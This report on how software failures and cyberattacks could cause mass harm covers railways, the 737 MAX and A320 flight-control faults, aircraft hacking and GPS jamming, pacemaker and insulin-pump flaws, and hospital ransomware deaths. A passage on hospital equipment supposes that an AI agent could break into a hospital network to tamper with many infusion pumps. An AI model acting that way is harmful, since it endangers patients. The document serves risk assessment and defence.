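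KPMG judged that an attack causing this kind of system-wide disruption had a "low likelihood" within two years. It based this judgement on the threat from attackers, the railway's vulnerabilities, the ways damage could spread, and existing defences and laws, but did not support it with a numerical probability. KPMG thought the state-backed groups that attack railways in Ukraine and Russia were unlikely to target Britain's railway, but warned that this could change.

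The KPMG study does not count casualties. KPMG expects passengers stuck on stopped trains to face some extra health and safety risk, which the railway would manage through its standard procedures, and expects crowded stations to have only a limited effect. People can still be harmed after a train has stopped safely, for instance if the carriage overheats or impatient passengers climb down onto the track. KPMG also expects about a third of those who give up on the train to travel another way, mainly by car or bus. Road travel is more dangerous than rail, so a long stoppage could cause some deaths on the roads.

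KPMG's review of earlier research includes one estimate of deaths, from a 2016 paper, which estimated that an attack leading to "unsafe movement" of a train could kill 100 people or more in the worst case. Such an attack would have to make trains move when they should not, whereas the attack whose cost KPMG estimated mostly slows or stops them.

### Security rules and old equipment

Rail security rules concentrate on operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as signalling. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require larger rail operators to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. Since 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration has required major railways to separate operational technology from office computers, control who has access and watch for intruders. The European railway security specification TS 50701,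 published in 2021, guides engineers in dividing a railway's systems into zones and protecting the connections between them.

Fines may be a smaller incentive than contracts. In its scenario, KPMG estimates that Network Rail could be fined £2.9 million if it mishandled its response to the attack, but would owe train and freight companies about £109.5 million for delays and cancellations.

Separating networks helps against an intruder who enters through an office computer, but much less against a person beside the track with a transmitter, because the equipment accepts commands without checking who sent them. Railways have to replace that equipment on trains and along the line while services continue to run, and this work can create its own risks. La Voz de Galicia cites a Spanish newspaper report that the failure before the Urda collision may have been connected with modernisation work under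 way on the line since 2021, though investigators have not confirmed this.

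## Aircraft software, the Boeing 737 MAX and false navigation signals

A train with a fault can stop and wait for help, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Switching off a suspect system is therefore safe only if the crew can fly without it. Between October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their own software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people and involved no attacker.

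### One faulty reading, two crashes

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make the plane unstable in rare situations. Albright (2019) explains in *Lion Air 610* that the company wanted to correct this without certifying a new aircraft type or requiring extra pilot training. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowered the nose when it was pointing too high.

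The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes near the nose that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS used only one of them at a time. Wings lose lift if this angle is too large, so when that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a misaligned sensor. The sensor's readings made the nose seem far too high, so the MCAS software, working as designed, lowered it. The pilots raised the nose using switches on their control columns, but the reading was still wrong, and seconds later MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019).

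Boeing relied on pilots to treat an MCAS fault like any other fault in the motor that moves the tail. Two cockpit switches cut power to that motor. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS wrongly activated repeatedly. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew did not understand the problem or know how to resolve it. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in its pilot manuals.

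The evening before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches to cut the motor's power and landed safely. But they did not clearly warn the next crew in their report. Bellamy (2019) lists poor reporting by pilots among the causes, along with gaps in training, flaws in the design and weak oversight of its certification.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines about the switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 got the same kind of false reading and used the switches, but a fallback that works in the first few seconds may fail a minute later. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made it extremely hard to move the tail by hand. When power to the motor returned, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

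The two crashes show that flight software can have enough control authority to kill, and that trained pilots with a written procedure may not be able to stop it. Replication, the fourth of the five steps from software to mass injury, matters less for airliners than for cars. An attacker would probably need many cars to pass the American threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but each of these crashes involved one aircraft and killed more than three times that number.

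The number of aircraft sharing a flaw would still affect the death toll. Nearly 400 MAX aircraft had the design flaw when regulators grounded them, but it endangered an aircraft only when a sensor gave a false reading. Sensors on different aircraft fail at unrelated times, so the two crashes came more than four months apart. Someone who could send false readings to the whole fleet at once would remove that delay. Neither crash suggests that anyone could do this, since the false readings came from the aircraft's own sensors.

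Boeing's fixes included changes to how the sensors supply information, along with better manuals and training, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). The new software compares both sensors and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The limit on nose-down force is more useful than the sensor comparison against an unforeseen fault because it reduces the damage whatever the cause of the false reading, although it is itself software, like the Jeep's low-speed checks.

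### The weekend recall of the A320

On many newer airliners, the pilots' commands reach the control surfaces through computers. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. Such radiation can alter values stored in a computer's memory.

The warning followed a JetBlue flight on 30 October (Kammel and Philip, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, 2025) in which the aircraft's nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The affected computer helps control the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025), corrupted data could move the elevators without a command and take the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

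Airbus asked airlines to modify around 6,000 aircraft. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to fit a safe version of the computer before the first flight on 30 November. Any aircraft that missed the deadline had to stay on the ground. Most needed only a quick update in the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed a different fix. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

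Airlines corrected more than 98% of the affected aircraft within three days, while Fiat Chrysler had repaired only 80% of its recalled vehicles after a year. Airlines have their own engineers and lose money on every grounded aircraft, whereas Jeep owners could ignore the recall and keep driving.

The drawback of correcting 6,000 aircraft over a weekend is that it leaves no time for a staged release. Sabotaging aircraft through an update would still be harder than sabotaging a car that downloads its own updates. Because each aircraft was updated in its cockpit on the ground, an intruder would have to corrupt the software before it reached the airlines, without anyone noticing.

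### The Homeland Security test on a Boeing 757

Neither Boeing's sensor fault nor Airbus's radiation fault required outside access to the aircraft's systems. In September 2016, a US government team tried to gain such access to a Boeing 757 parked at Atlantic City airport in New Jersey. The team's leader, Robert Hickey of the Department of Homeland Security, announced the result at a conference in November 2017. Defense Daily quotes him as saying that he broke in remotely within two days, without anyone touching the aircraft or any help from an insider. CBS News' *Experts working with Homeland Security hacked into Boeing 757* reports that the team got in through the aircraft's radio communications.

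Hickey said the team was able to "establish a presence on the systems of the aircraft". Boeing insisted that the team had not taken control of the flight systems, according to Business Insider's *A Boeing 757 was hacked and now DHS is worried more planes*. Both statements can be true, because an aircraft has many computers and an intruder could get into one that handles messages or maintenance data without being able to affect the steering. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far the team got.

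The 757 would also be hard to crash through software alone, because its pilots move the main control surfaces through cables and hydraulics. An intruder who reached the autopilot could perhaps turn the aircraft, but the pilots could disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. On newer designs, computers handle more of the pilots' commands, but they also tend to be better protected against intruders.

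AVweb's *DHS Hacked Airliner Systems* reports a claim that about 90% of the aircraft in service had similar weaknesses. If so, the test's findings apply to far more than one ageing model. But AIN (2018) reports that researchers saw no major risk to airlines at the time because the hack required so much expertise. AI tools could increase the risk by making that expertise easier to obtain.

Nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems used to fly and navigate an aircraft, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report warns that growing connections between aircraft and outside systems create more opportunities for attack.

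An aircraft can become easier to reach through outside networks decades after it was designed. In June 2026 the FAA set extra security requirements for a modification that Honeywell designed for the 757-200, which Boeing stopped making in 2004. The modification connects outside networks to the aircraft's "previously isolated electronic assets" (ARSA, 2026).

### False warnings and false messages

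An attacker might also mislead the pilots without touching the controls. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (January 2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of two flaws in the system.

One flaw could make nonexistent aircraft appear on cockpit displays and trigger unnecessary instructions to climb or descend, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025). The other could suppress climb and descend instructions altogether. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025) adds that CISA knew of no attacks using the flaws and that an attack would be complex. An attacker would have to be within radio range and could not act over the internet.

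Suppressing TCAS warnings would remove a late safeguard, but people would die only if air traffic control and the pilots had already failed to keep the aircraft apart. A false TCAS instruction would come closer to controlling the aircraft, because crews normally obey these instructions at once. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. Pilots now learn to follow TCAS over the controller, which guards against a repeat of that accident but also makes them more likely to obey a false instruction.

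Text messages between aircraft and the ground have a similar weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), which has the same title as the July report, found that attackers could intercept these messages or send false ones because the systems don't adequately verify the sender. A false message might cancel a flight's clearance. The message doesn't itself move the aircraft, so the pilots can question it by voice if it looks suspicious.

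### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is far more common than either of these. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver gives a wrong position that may look normal. IATA, the main trade association for airlines, considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because crews take longer to notice it (*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026). IATA collects data recorded by aircraft and reports from crews.

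| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The 2025 rate amounts to about one loss for every 18 flights, although one flight can have several losses. The rate was 43% higher than in 2023, but nearly all of that increase came in 2024. IATA warned that airlines might still report more events from 2025.

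Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) reports faster increases between 2023 and 2025, of 67% in jamming events and 193% in spoofing events. RTÉ describes the 193% as an overall increase in interference, but that fits the aircraft data much less well. The spoofing figure is hard to check against that data because IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in it. In July 2026, EASA warned that jamming and spoofing were becoming more severe and sophisticated.

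The problem is also spreading beyond war zones. According to IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region*, signal losses have risen significantly since September 2025 in the airspace of Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. Crews there have had to go back to conventional navigation.

A false position can affect an aircraft's flight more directly than a false text message can. The autopilot can follow a route calculated from the aircraft's position, so a wrong position can send the aircraft off course without anybody touching its controls. A false position cannot make the aircraft dive as MCAS did, because the autopilot still flies normally, but along the wrong path. That path could lead into a hillside or cross another aircraft's.

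Several protections also use the same satellite signals, so interference could make them fail together. According to IATA, the equipment that warns crews about high ground may give false warnings to pull up or stay silent when it should sound. Interference can also disrupt the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and the position reports that aircraft broadcast to controllers. An aircraft's receiver can take more than 30 minutes to recover after leaving the affected area.

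Crews can check their position against ground-based radio beacons or against inertial systems, which track the aircraft's motion without any outside signal. They can also look out of the window or ask a controller to guide them by radar. These fallbacks usually work. IATA's programme recorded about 1.5 million GPS losses between August 2021 and December 2025, and very few known crashes have any link to GPS interference.

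That record is less useful for judging a deliberate attempt to cause a crash, because it covers few such attempts, if any. IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate interference affecting civil aviation, and they may well be targeting drones or missiles. An attacker who wanted to crash an airliner could choose a time when the crew had fewer ways to notice a false position.

### A crash during military jamming

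Early on 14 May 2026, a small air ambulance hit a mountainside near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the military had warned pilots to expect the jamming.

On a moonless night in the mountains, the crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS and asked for headings. A controller gave them directions by radar but told them they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude, according to UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026). Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. A controller asked the military to stop the jamming, and the crew then received clearance to approach the airport by sight, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

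The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not determined the probable cause of the crash. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin, says only that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) goes further, calling the NTSB's preliminary report the first in which the board has held GPS jamming to be a factor. After losing GPS, the crew still had a radar controller and could look outside, but the aircraft crashed. Looking outside is a much weaker fallback in darkness than it appears on a list of procedures.

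The laboratory's Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands range, says some of them involve spoofing. He says the Army placed jammers around the range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. A missing position is usually safer than a wrong one, provided the crew can manage without it.

An airliner would probably have coped better, since it normally carries inertial navigation, which small aircraft often lack. But jamming can affect every aircraft within range at once, and each may then need a controller's help. A fallback that depends on a few controllers could be overloaded, as Waymo's remote confirmation system was when San Francisco lost power.

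### What protects the flight controls

Designers keep the systems that fly an aircraft separate from those that passengers and maintenance staff use, but even a minor fault can weaken that separation. The FAA found problems with the locking features on some network connections in certain Bombardier business jets. Its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (February 2026), requires owners to install such locks.

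Redundant computers protect against broken parts, but much less against an attack, because an attacker who can break into one computer can probably break into an identical one. Airbus uses two kinds of flight-control computer on the A320, with different hardware and software, so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect the other. Redundancy also helps only if the aircraft's software uses it. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings.

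Certification should catch such mistakes before an aircraft carries passengers, but the FAA certified the MAX on the basis of assumptions about pilots that proved wrong. When a design has features that the ordinary rules do not cover, such as new network connections, the FAA attaches "special conditions". According to GAO, the applicant assesses the security risks, proposes protections and tests them, and the FAA must be satisfied before it approves the aircraft. Some airlines must then run a security programme for as long as they operate the aircraft, covering who has access to its networks and software.

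Pilots and controllers can notice a problem that no designer foresaw, and they can talk to each other by voice when a display looks wrong. Their equipment also needs protection. GAO's July report found that the FAA had fully implemented only three of its seven objectives for defending its own networks and systems. Its September report found that the agency could not detect every kind of radio interference in real time. The FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems that GAO examined.

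### Aircraft security rules in the United States and Europe

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to revise its rules to secure flight-control and guidance systems against unauthorised access. In August 2024 the FAA proposed a rule that would apply to large aircraft, engines and propellers. FLYING's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* gives the threshold for large aircraft as more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds (8.6 tonnes). Manufacturers would have to assess the security risks and deal with any weaknesses they found.

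The rule was still not final in July 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office, which must approve it before publication.

The proposed rule would largely turn earlier special conditions into general requirements. The FAA still imposes those conditions case by case, as it did for Honeywell's modification of the 757, so the gap left by the delay is limited. A general rule would save manufacturers time and make the requirements more consistent. It would mainly affect new designs and modifications, so many older aircraft would keep flying as they are.

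Lynch (2025), in *Cybersecurity Takes Step Forward*, describes the FAA as trying to catch up with its European counterpart, EASA, which added cybersecurity to its certification standards for large aircraft in 2020. Another set of European rules, Part-IS, requires aviation organisations to manage their information-security risks and report incidents. It began to apply to manufacturers and airports in October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services in February 2026. Part-IS extends regulation beyond the aircraft's design to the companies whose staff and computers an intruder could exploit.

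The American proposal would not have prevented the jamming in New Mexico. It covers malicious software and unauthorised access, but its definition of an electronic attack excludes jamming, and the air ambulance was also too small to be covered. In its September report, GAO recommended that the FAA monitor jamming and spoofing continuously and strengthen the checks on text messages to aircraft. The Department of Transportation agreed to all nine recommendations in the report.

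## Pacemakers, insulin pumps and hospital systems

Software in pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps controls a heartbeat or a dose, so one wrong command can kill. Pacemakers send small electrical pulses to hearts that beat too slowly or irregularly. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm and corrects it with a shock. An insulin pump, which people with diabetes wear outside the body, delivers insulin under the skin. Unlike a pilot, who can disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot, a person with a pacemaker has no switch to disconnect it, and may not notice that its settings have changed until they feel ill.

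Getting that command to the device is harder. An implant's radio typically works over a few metres, so an attacker has to get close to each patient in turn. An attacker could threaten one person this way, but not hundreds unless something connects the implants to a wider network.

### Attacks at close range

In 2008 Halperin and colleagues published *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, a laboratory study of a defibrillator that had gone on sale in the United States in 2003. They worked out part of its radio protocol and sent it their own commands. According to *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008), Halperin's team could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the device's treatments and induce fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill within minutes. A defibrillator normally treats that rhythm, so someone who could do both would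 cause the harm and remove the safeguard through the same radio link.

A password would keep strangers from reprogramming a patient's implant, but it could also lock out an emergency doctor who needs to reprogram it while the patient is unconscious. Denning and colleagues proposed that the patient wear a separate device that would block unknown equipment for as long as it was worn. Emergency staff could take it off to get access to the implant.

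Insulin pumps had a similar weakness. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about certain MiniMed pumps made by Medtronic. ExecutiveGov reported that a person nearby could change a pump's settings to stop the insulin or deliver too much, and that the FDA had confirmed 4,000 affected users and was looking for more. The pumps could not receive wireless updates, so the FDA recommended replacing them. According to a 2022 warning, a later MiniMed series was vulnerable only while the pump was pairing with another part of the system, and the attacker still had to be nearby.

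### The dispute over St. Jude's implants

Many people with heart implants keep a transmitter at home, often beside the bed. It collects data from the implant by radio and sends it to their clinic. This can reveal problems early and save the patient a trip, but it also puts a radio connected to an outside network within range of the implant. An attacker who took over the transmitter would not have to go near the patient, and one who took over thousands of them might reach as many patients.

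St. Jude Medical, an American maker of heart implants, sold a transmitter called Merlin@home. On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report with the security company MedSec alleging serious flaws in the transmitter and the implants. Muddy Waters expected St. Jude to lose up to half its revenue, according to *Market Report Calls Into Question St. Jude Medical EP Device Safety, Cybersecurity* (Fornell, 2016). St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

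Fortune's *St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors* (2016) reports that the company dismissed the claims as "false and misleading". In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, St. Jude said that to drain an implant's battery in the way the report described, a hacker would have to be within seven feet (about 2 metres) of a patient who stayed still for days. The implant would also vibrate to warn the patient when the battery ran low. This is a good argument against the threat of a hacker carrying a radio, but it is weaker against a hijacked transmitter, which may be within range of the patient every night.

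Outside experts could not at first confirm or rule out the flaws. University of Michigan researchers concluded that the report did not prove they existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). Part of the disagreement was about a screenshot that Muddy Waters had presented as evidence of a crashed implant. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the Michigan work was not conclusive either, since a real attack could have produced the same image. Muddy Waters replied that it had left out the technical details to avoid helping attackers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant readers could not check a claim the firm stood to profit from.

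St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec in September. The following month, Muddy Waters filed in court a 53-page report by Bishop Fox, a security firm that said it had validated the claims with help from outside specialists (Lincoln Daily News). One of those specialists later wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the team had independently validated some of the flaws.

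The FDA largely ended the technical argument with its *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (29 August 2017), which covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The health company Abbott had by then bought St. Jude. The notice confirmed that an unauthorised person could use commercially available equipment to change a pacemaker's commands, which could drain the battery or pace the heart wrongly. MedSec was therefore right that there were flaws, but the FDA knew of no patient harmed by the flaws and advised doctors against precautionary removal of the pacemakers.

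### The risk of updating a pacemaker

The notice was legally a recall, but patients kept their pacemakers and could receive new software. The software checks that any equipment trying to communicate with the pacemaker has permission. Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quotes an expert who called the recall the first of its kind to affect implanted devices.

Installing the update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA listed the rates of malfunctions that St. Jude had seen in earlier updates. Applying those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers gives a rough estimate of how many would malfunction.

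| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, so the old software reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Fourteen failed pacemakers might cause fewer than 14 deaths, because some patients need pacing only occasionally. For those who depend on it, the FDA told doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement were at hand. Even so, the update would make 14 pacemakers fail, whereas no one is known to have been hurt by hackers. Nobody knows the chance of a harmful attack over a pacemaker's remaining life, but if an attack and a failed update would be equally serious, the update is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 3 in 100,000. The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, who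 could consider how much the patient depended on pacing and how old the device was.

Patients also had to visit a clinic to get the update because Abbott could not send it to pacemakers through the home transmitter. This slowed the repair, but it meant that no one could send a harmful update to many pacemakers by the same route. Abbott released a similar update for its implanted defibrillators in April 2018.

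### When phones and sensors go wrong

Many diabetes devices now send their warnings to the patient's phone. A continuous glucose monitor, for example, uses a sensor under the skin to measure sugar levels and can sound an alarm on the phone if they fall too low. In February 2025 the FDA warned that some users had not received or heard alarms they believed they had set up correctly. No attacker caused these failures, but some of them may have contributed to serious harm, including death, according to the American Hospital Association (2025).

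Other faults have had effects a hacker might want to cause. Control Global's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people* describes a Tandem insulin pump whose phone app could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Muddy Waters had claimed that a hacker could drain a heart implant's battery in a similar way.

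The same article describes Abbott glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings, which may lead people to eat too much or skip a dose of insulin. By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths. The article counts these failures as "cyber incidents" even though nobody tampered with the devices, so its title is easy to misread as evidence of hacking. The sensor case is still the most relevant one here for judging scale, because it suggests that one shared fault can injure hundreds of people without sending any command to a pump, if patients act on the false readings. However, the injuries occurred in separate homes rather than in a single event like a train crash.

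### Whether hackers have harmed anyone through a device

The FDA's public list of its security alerts includes the St. Jude and MiniMed cases. According to a September 2026 copy of the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, the agency knows of no injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents in any of the listed cases. It also knows of no device in clinical use that anyone has "purposely targeted".

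This record is reassuring, but it covers only the flaws on the list, and the agency relies heavily on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. If someone with diabetes dies of low blood sugar, the death may look the same whether the person misjudged a dose or a hacker changed it. An investigator would have to suspect the pump and examine it to tell the difference. A few such attacks could have gone unnoticed, though probably not many.

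Some of the alerts concern hospital equipment that is easier to reach than an implant. In 2015 the company Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could access one of Hospira's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, through a hospital's network. An AI agent on a distant server cannot get within two metres of a pacemaker, but it could try to break into a hospital network. There it might find many pumps of the same model connected to very sick patients. Nurses could stop a pump that was giving the wrong dose, but they would struggle to check every pump in the building at once.

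A flaw in shared software can also affect devices from more than one manufacturer. In 2022 the FDA warned of flaws in Axeda, a remote-support program that several companies had built into numerous medical devices. An attacker who exploited them could take full control of the computer Axeda ran on and, in some cases, change how the medical device worked.

### Deaths during attacks on hospital computers

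There is much stronger evidence of deaths from attacks on ordinary hospital computers, even though these do not control a heartbeat or a dose. Most of these attacks use ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. Staff may then be unable to see which drugs a patient takes or is allergic to. According to SecureWorld (2024), scans may be unavailable, laboratory results have to be delivered by hand, and nurses cannot monitor patients remotely. Ambulances may have to take people with heart attacks or strokes to hospitals further away.

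In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) measured how ransomware attacks on US hospitals affected patient deaths. They built a database of attacks and linked it to payment records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

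Two choices in the method make the result more convincing. First, Neprash and colleagues compared each attacked hospital with others that would themselves be attacked at least five weeks later, because hospitals that suffer attacks may differ from those that do not, perhaps in having older computers and less money. Second, they looked at patients who had been admitted before anyone knew about the attack. Ambulances go elsewhere during an attack and hospitals postpone routine treatment, so a rise in deaths among new patients might only mean that the hospital was admitting sicker people.

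The increase in any one patient's risk of dying is smaller than it sounds. SecureWorld reported, based on an earlier version of the study, that about three in every 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die, and about four do during an attack. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is "still a really unlikely event". The study covers only Medicare patients, so the effect on younger people could differ. It also counts only deaths in hospital, so it misses anyone who died after an early discharge or in an ambulance on a longer route.

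In a hospital with 300 Medicare patients, about nine deaths would be normal and about 12 would be expected during an attack, but nobody could tell from these averages which three patients would otherwise have survived. Chance often moves a figure of nine up or down by three, so one hospital's records could not reliably reveal the increase. Neprash and her colleagues could detect it only by combining data from many attacks.

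At one extra death per 100 patients, an attack would have to affect about 5,000 Medicare patients to kill 50 of them. A typical hospital has far fewer patients in its beds, so an attacker would probably need to disrupt many hospitals at once, for example through a supplier they all depend on.

### The Synnovis attack in London

Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the National Health Service in south-east London, was such a supplier. On 3 June 2024, criminals infected its computers with ransomware. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists several hospital trusts and family doctors in six London boroughs among the services affected. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

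A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the attack. TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds* quotes the trust as saying that its detailed review of the patient's care found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death, while Pharmacy Business (2025) calls it "one of the first confirmations".

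Investigators can examine one patient's records in far more detail than a statistical study can, including when a doctor ordered a test, when the result arrived and which treatment depended on it. They still have to judge what would have happened if the result had come on time, and a very sick patient might have died anyway. The trust did not disclose the other factors in the death, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delay mattered. A single confirmed death is also a poor guide to the total, because hospitals do not investigate every death in this way and a late test result may never appear as a cause on a death certificate.

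The Synnovis attack affected many hospitals because they shared one laboratory service. The criminals did not need to control a medical device. They apparently wanted money rather than deaths, and TechRadar reports that they demanded a $50 million ransom. Someone who did want to kill could attack at a worse time, such as during a flu epidemic or just after a bombing, when hospitals would need more blood tests and have fewer staff to spare.

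### What American law requires of manufacturers

Since 29 March 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to show the FDA that they have addressed cybersecurity. Congress added the requirement in December 2022 as section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

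When a manufacturer applies to sell such a device, it must give the FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including how it will work with outsiders who report them;
- evidence of processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, along with a commitment to supply updates;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device, including those that other companies wrote.

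The mention of related systems matters for implants, since St. Jude's pacemakers depended on a transmitter outside the body. The list of components helps with flaws like those in Axeda. Without it, a manufacturer may have to search its products for the faulty program, and a hospital may have no way to check for itself.

The FDA's current guidance on meeting these duties, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from February 2026 and covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit. Its recommendations are not binding, unlike section 524B. It replaced a June 2025 version through a type of revision that DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) says is used for minor changes and technical clarifications.

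Section 524B does not apply to applications that the FDA received before 29 March 2023, even if it approved the device later. A manufacturer that changes an older device must comply if the change needs FDA review. This brings some older devices under the law, but it may also discourage some manufacturers from changing old designs. The pacemakers in the 2017 recall and the pumps in the 2019 warning predate the law.

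Old equipment is common in hospitals. In March 2026 RunSafe Security surveyed 551 people who help buy medical devices for healthcare organisations. According to TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive*, nearly 30% said they used devices the manufacturer no longer supported, and 44% said they ran unsupported devices with known, unrepaired flaws. The 44% makes sense only as a share of the first group, which would be about 13% of everyone surveyed. The survey also found that 56% of respondents had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% a year earlier. RunSafe sells security software for such equipment, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

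Buyers can pressure manufacturers of monitors or infusion pumps, and a hospital can replace an old model when it can afford a new one. But replacing a pacemaker requires a risky operation, so many patients will keep an older implant until its battery runs down.

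## Exploding pagers, home appliances and household robots

Most household electronics can do far less to the body than a pacemaker or an insulin pump. A phone can ring, flash or vibrate, but none of these will injure its owner. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had arranged for the devices to contain explosives, so the attack is limited evidence about ordinary electronics. Ordinary appliances might do more damage through the power grid than by injuring people directly, while household robots can walk up to people.

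### The attacks in Lebanon

The pagers belonged to Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party that had been firing rockets into Israel for almost a year. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had warned members against mobile phones because Israel could track them, and the group needed to replace its old pagers. *Survivors of Israel’s pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* (Mroue and El Deeb, 2025) describes how Israel, after years of planning, infiltrated Hezbollah's supply chain and sold it rigged pagers through shell companies. A Hezbollah official told Mroue and El Deeb that the group had ordered 15,000 pagers. Only 8,000 arrived, and Hezbollah had handed out nearly half of those.

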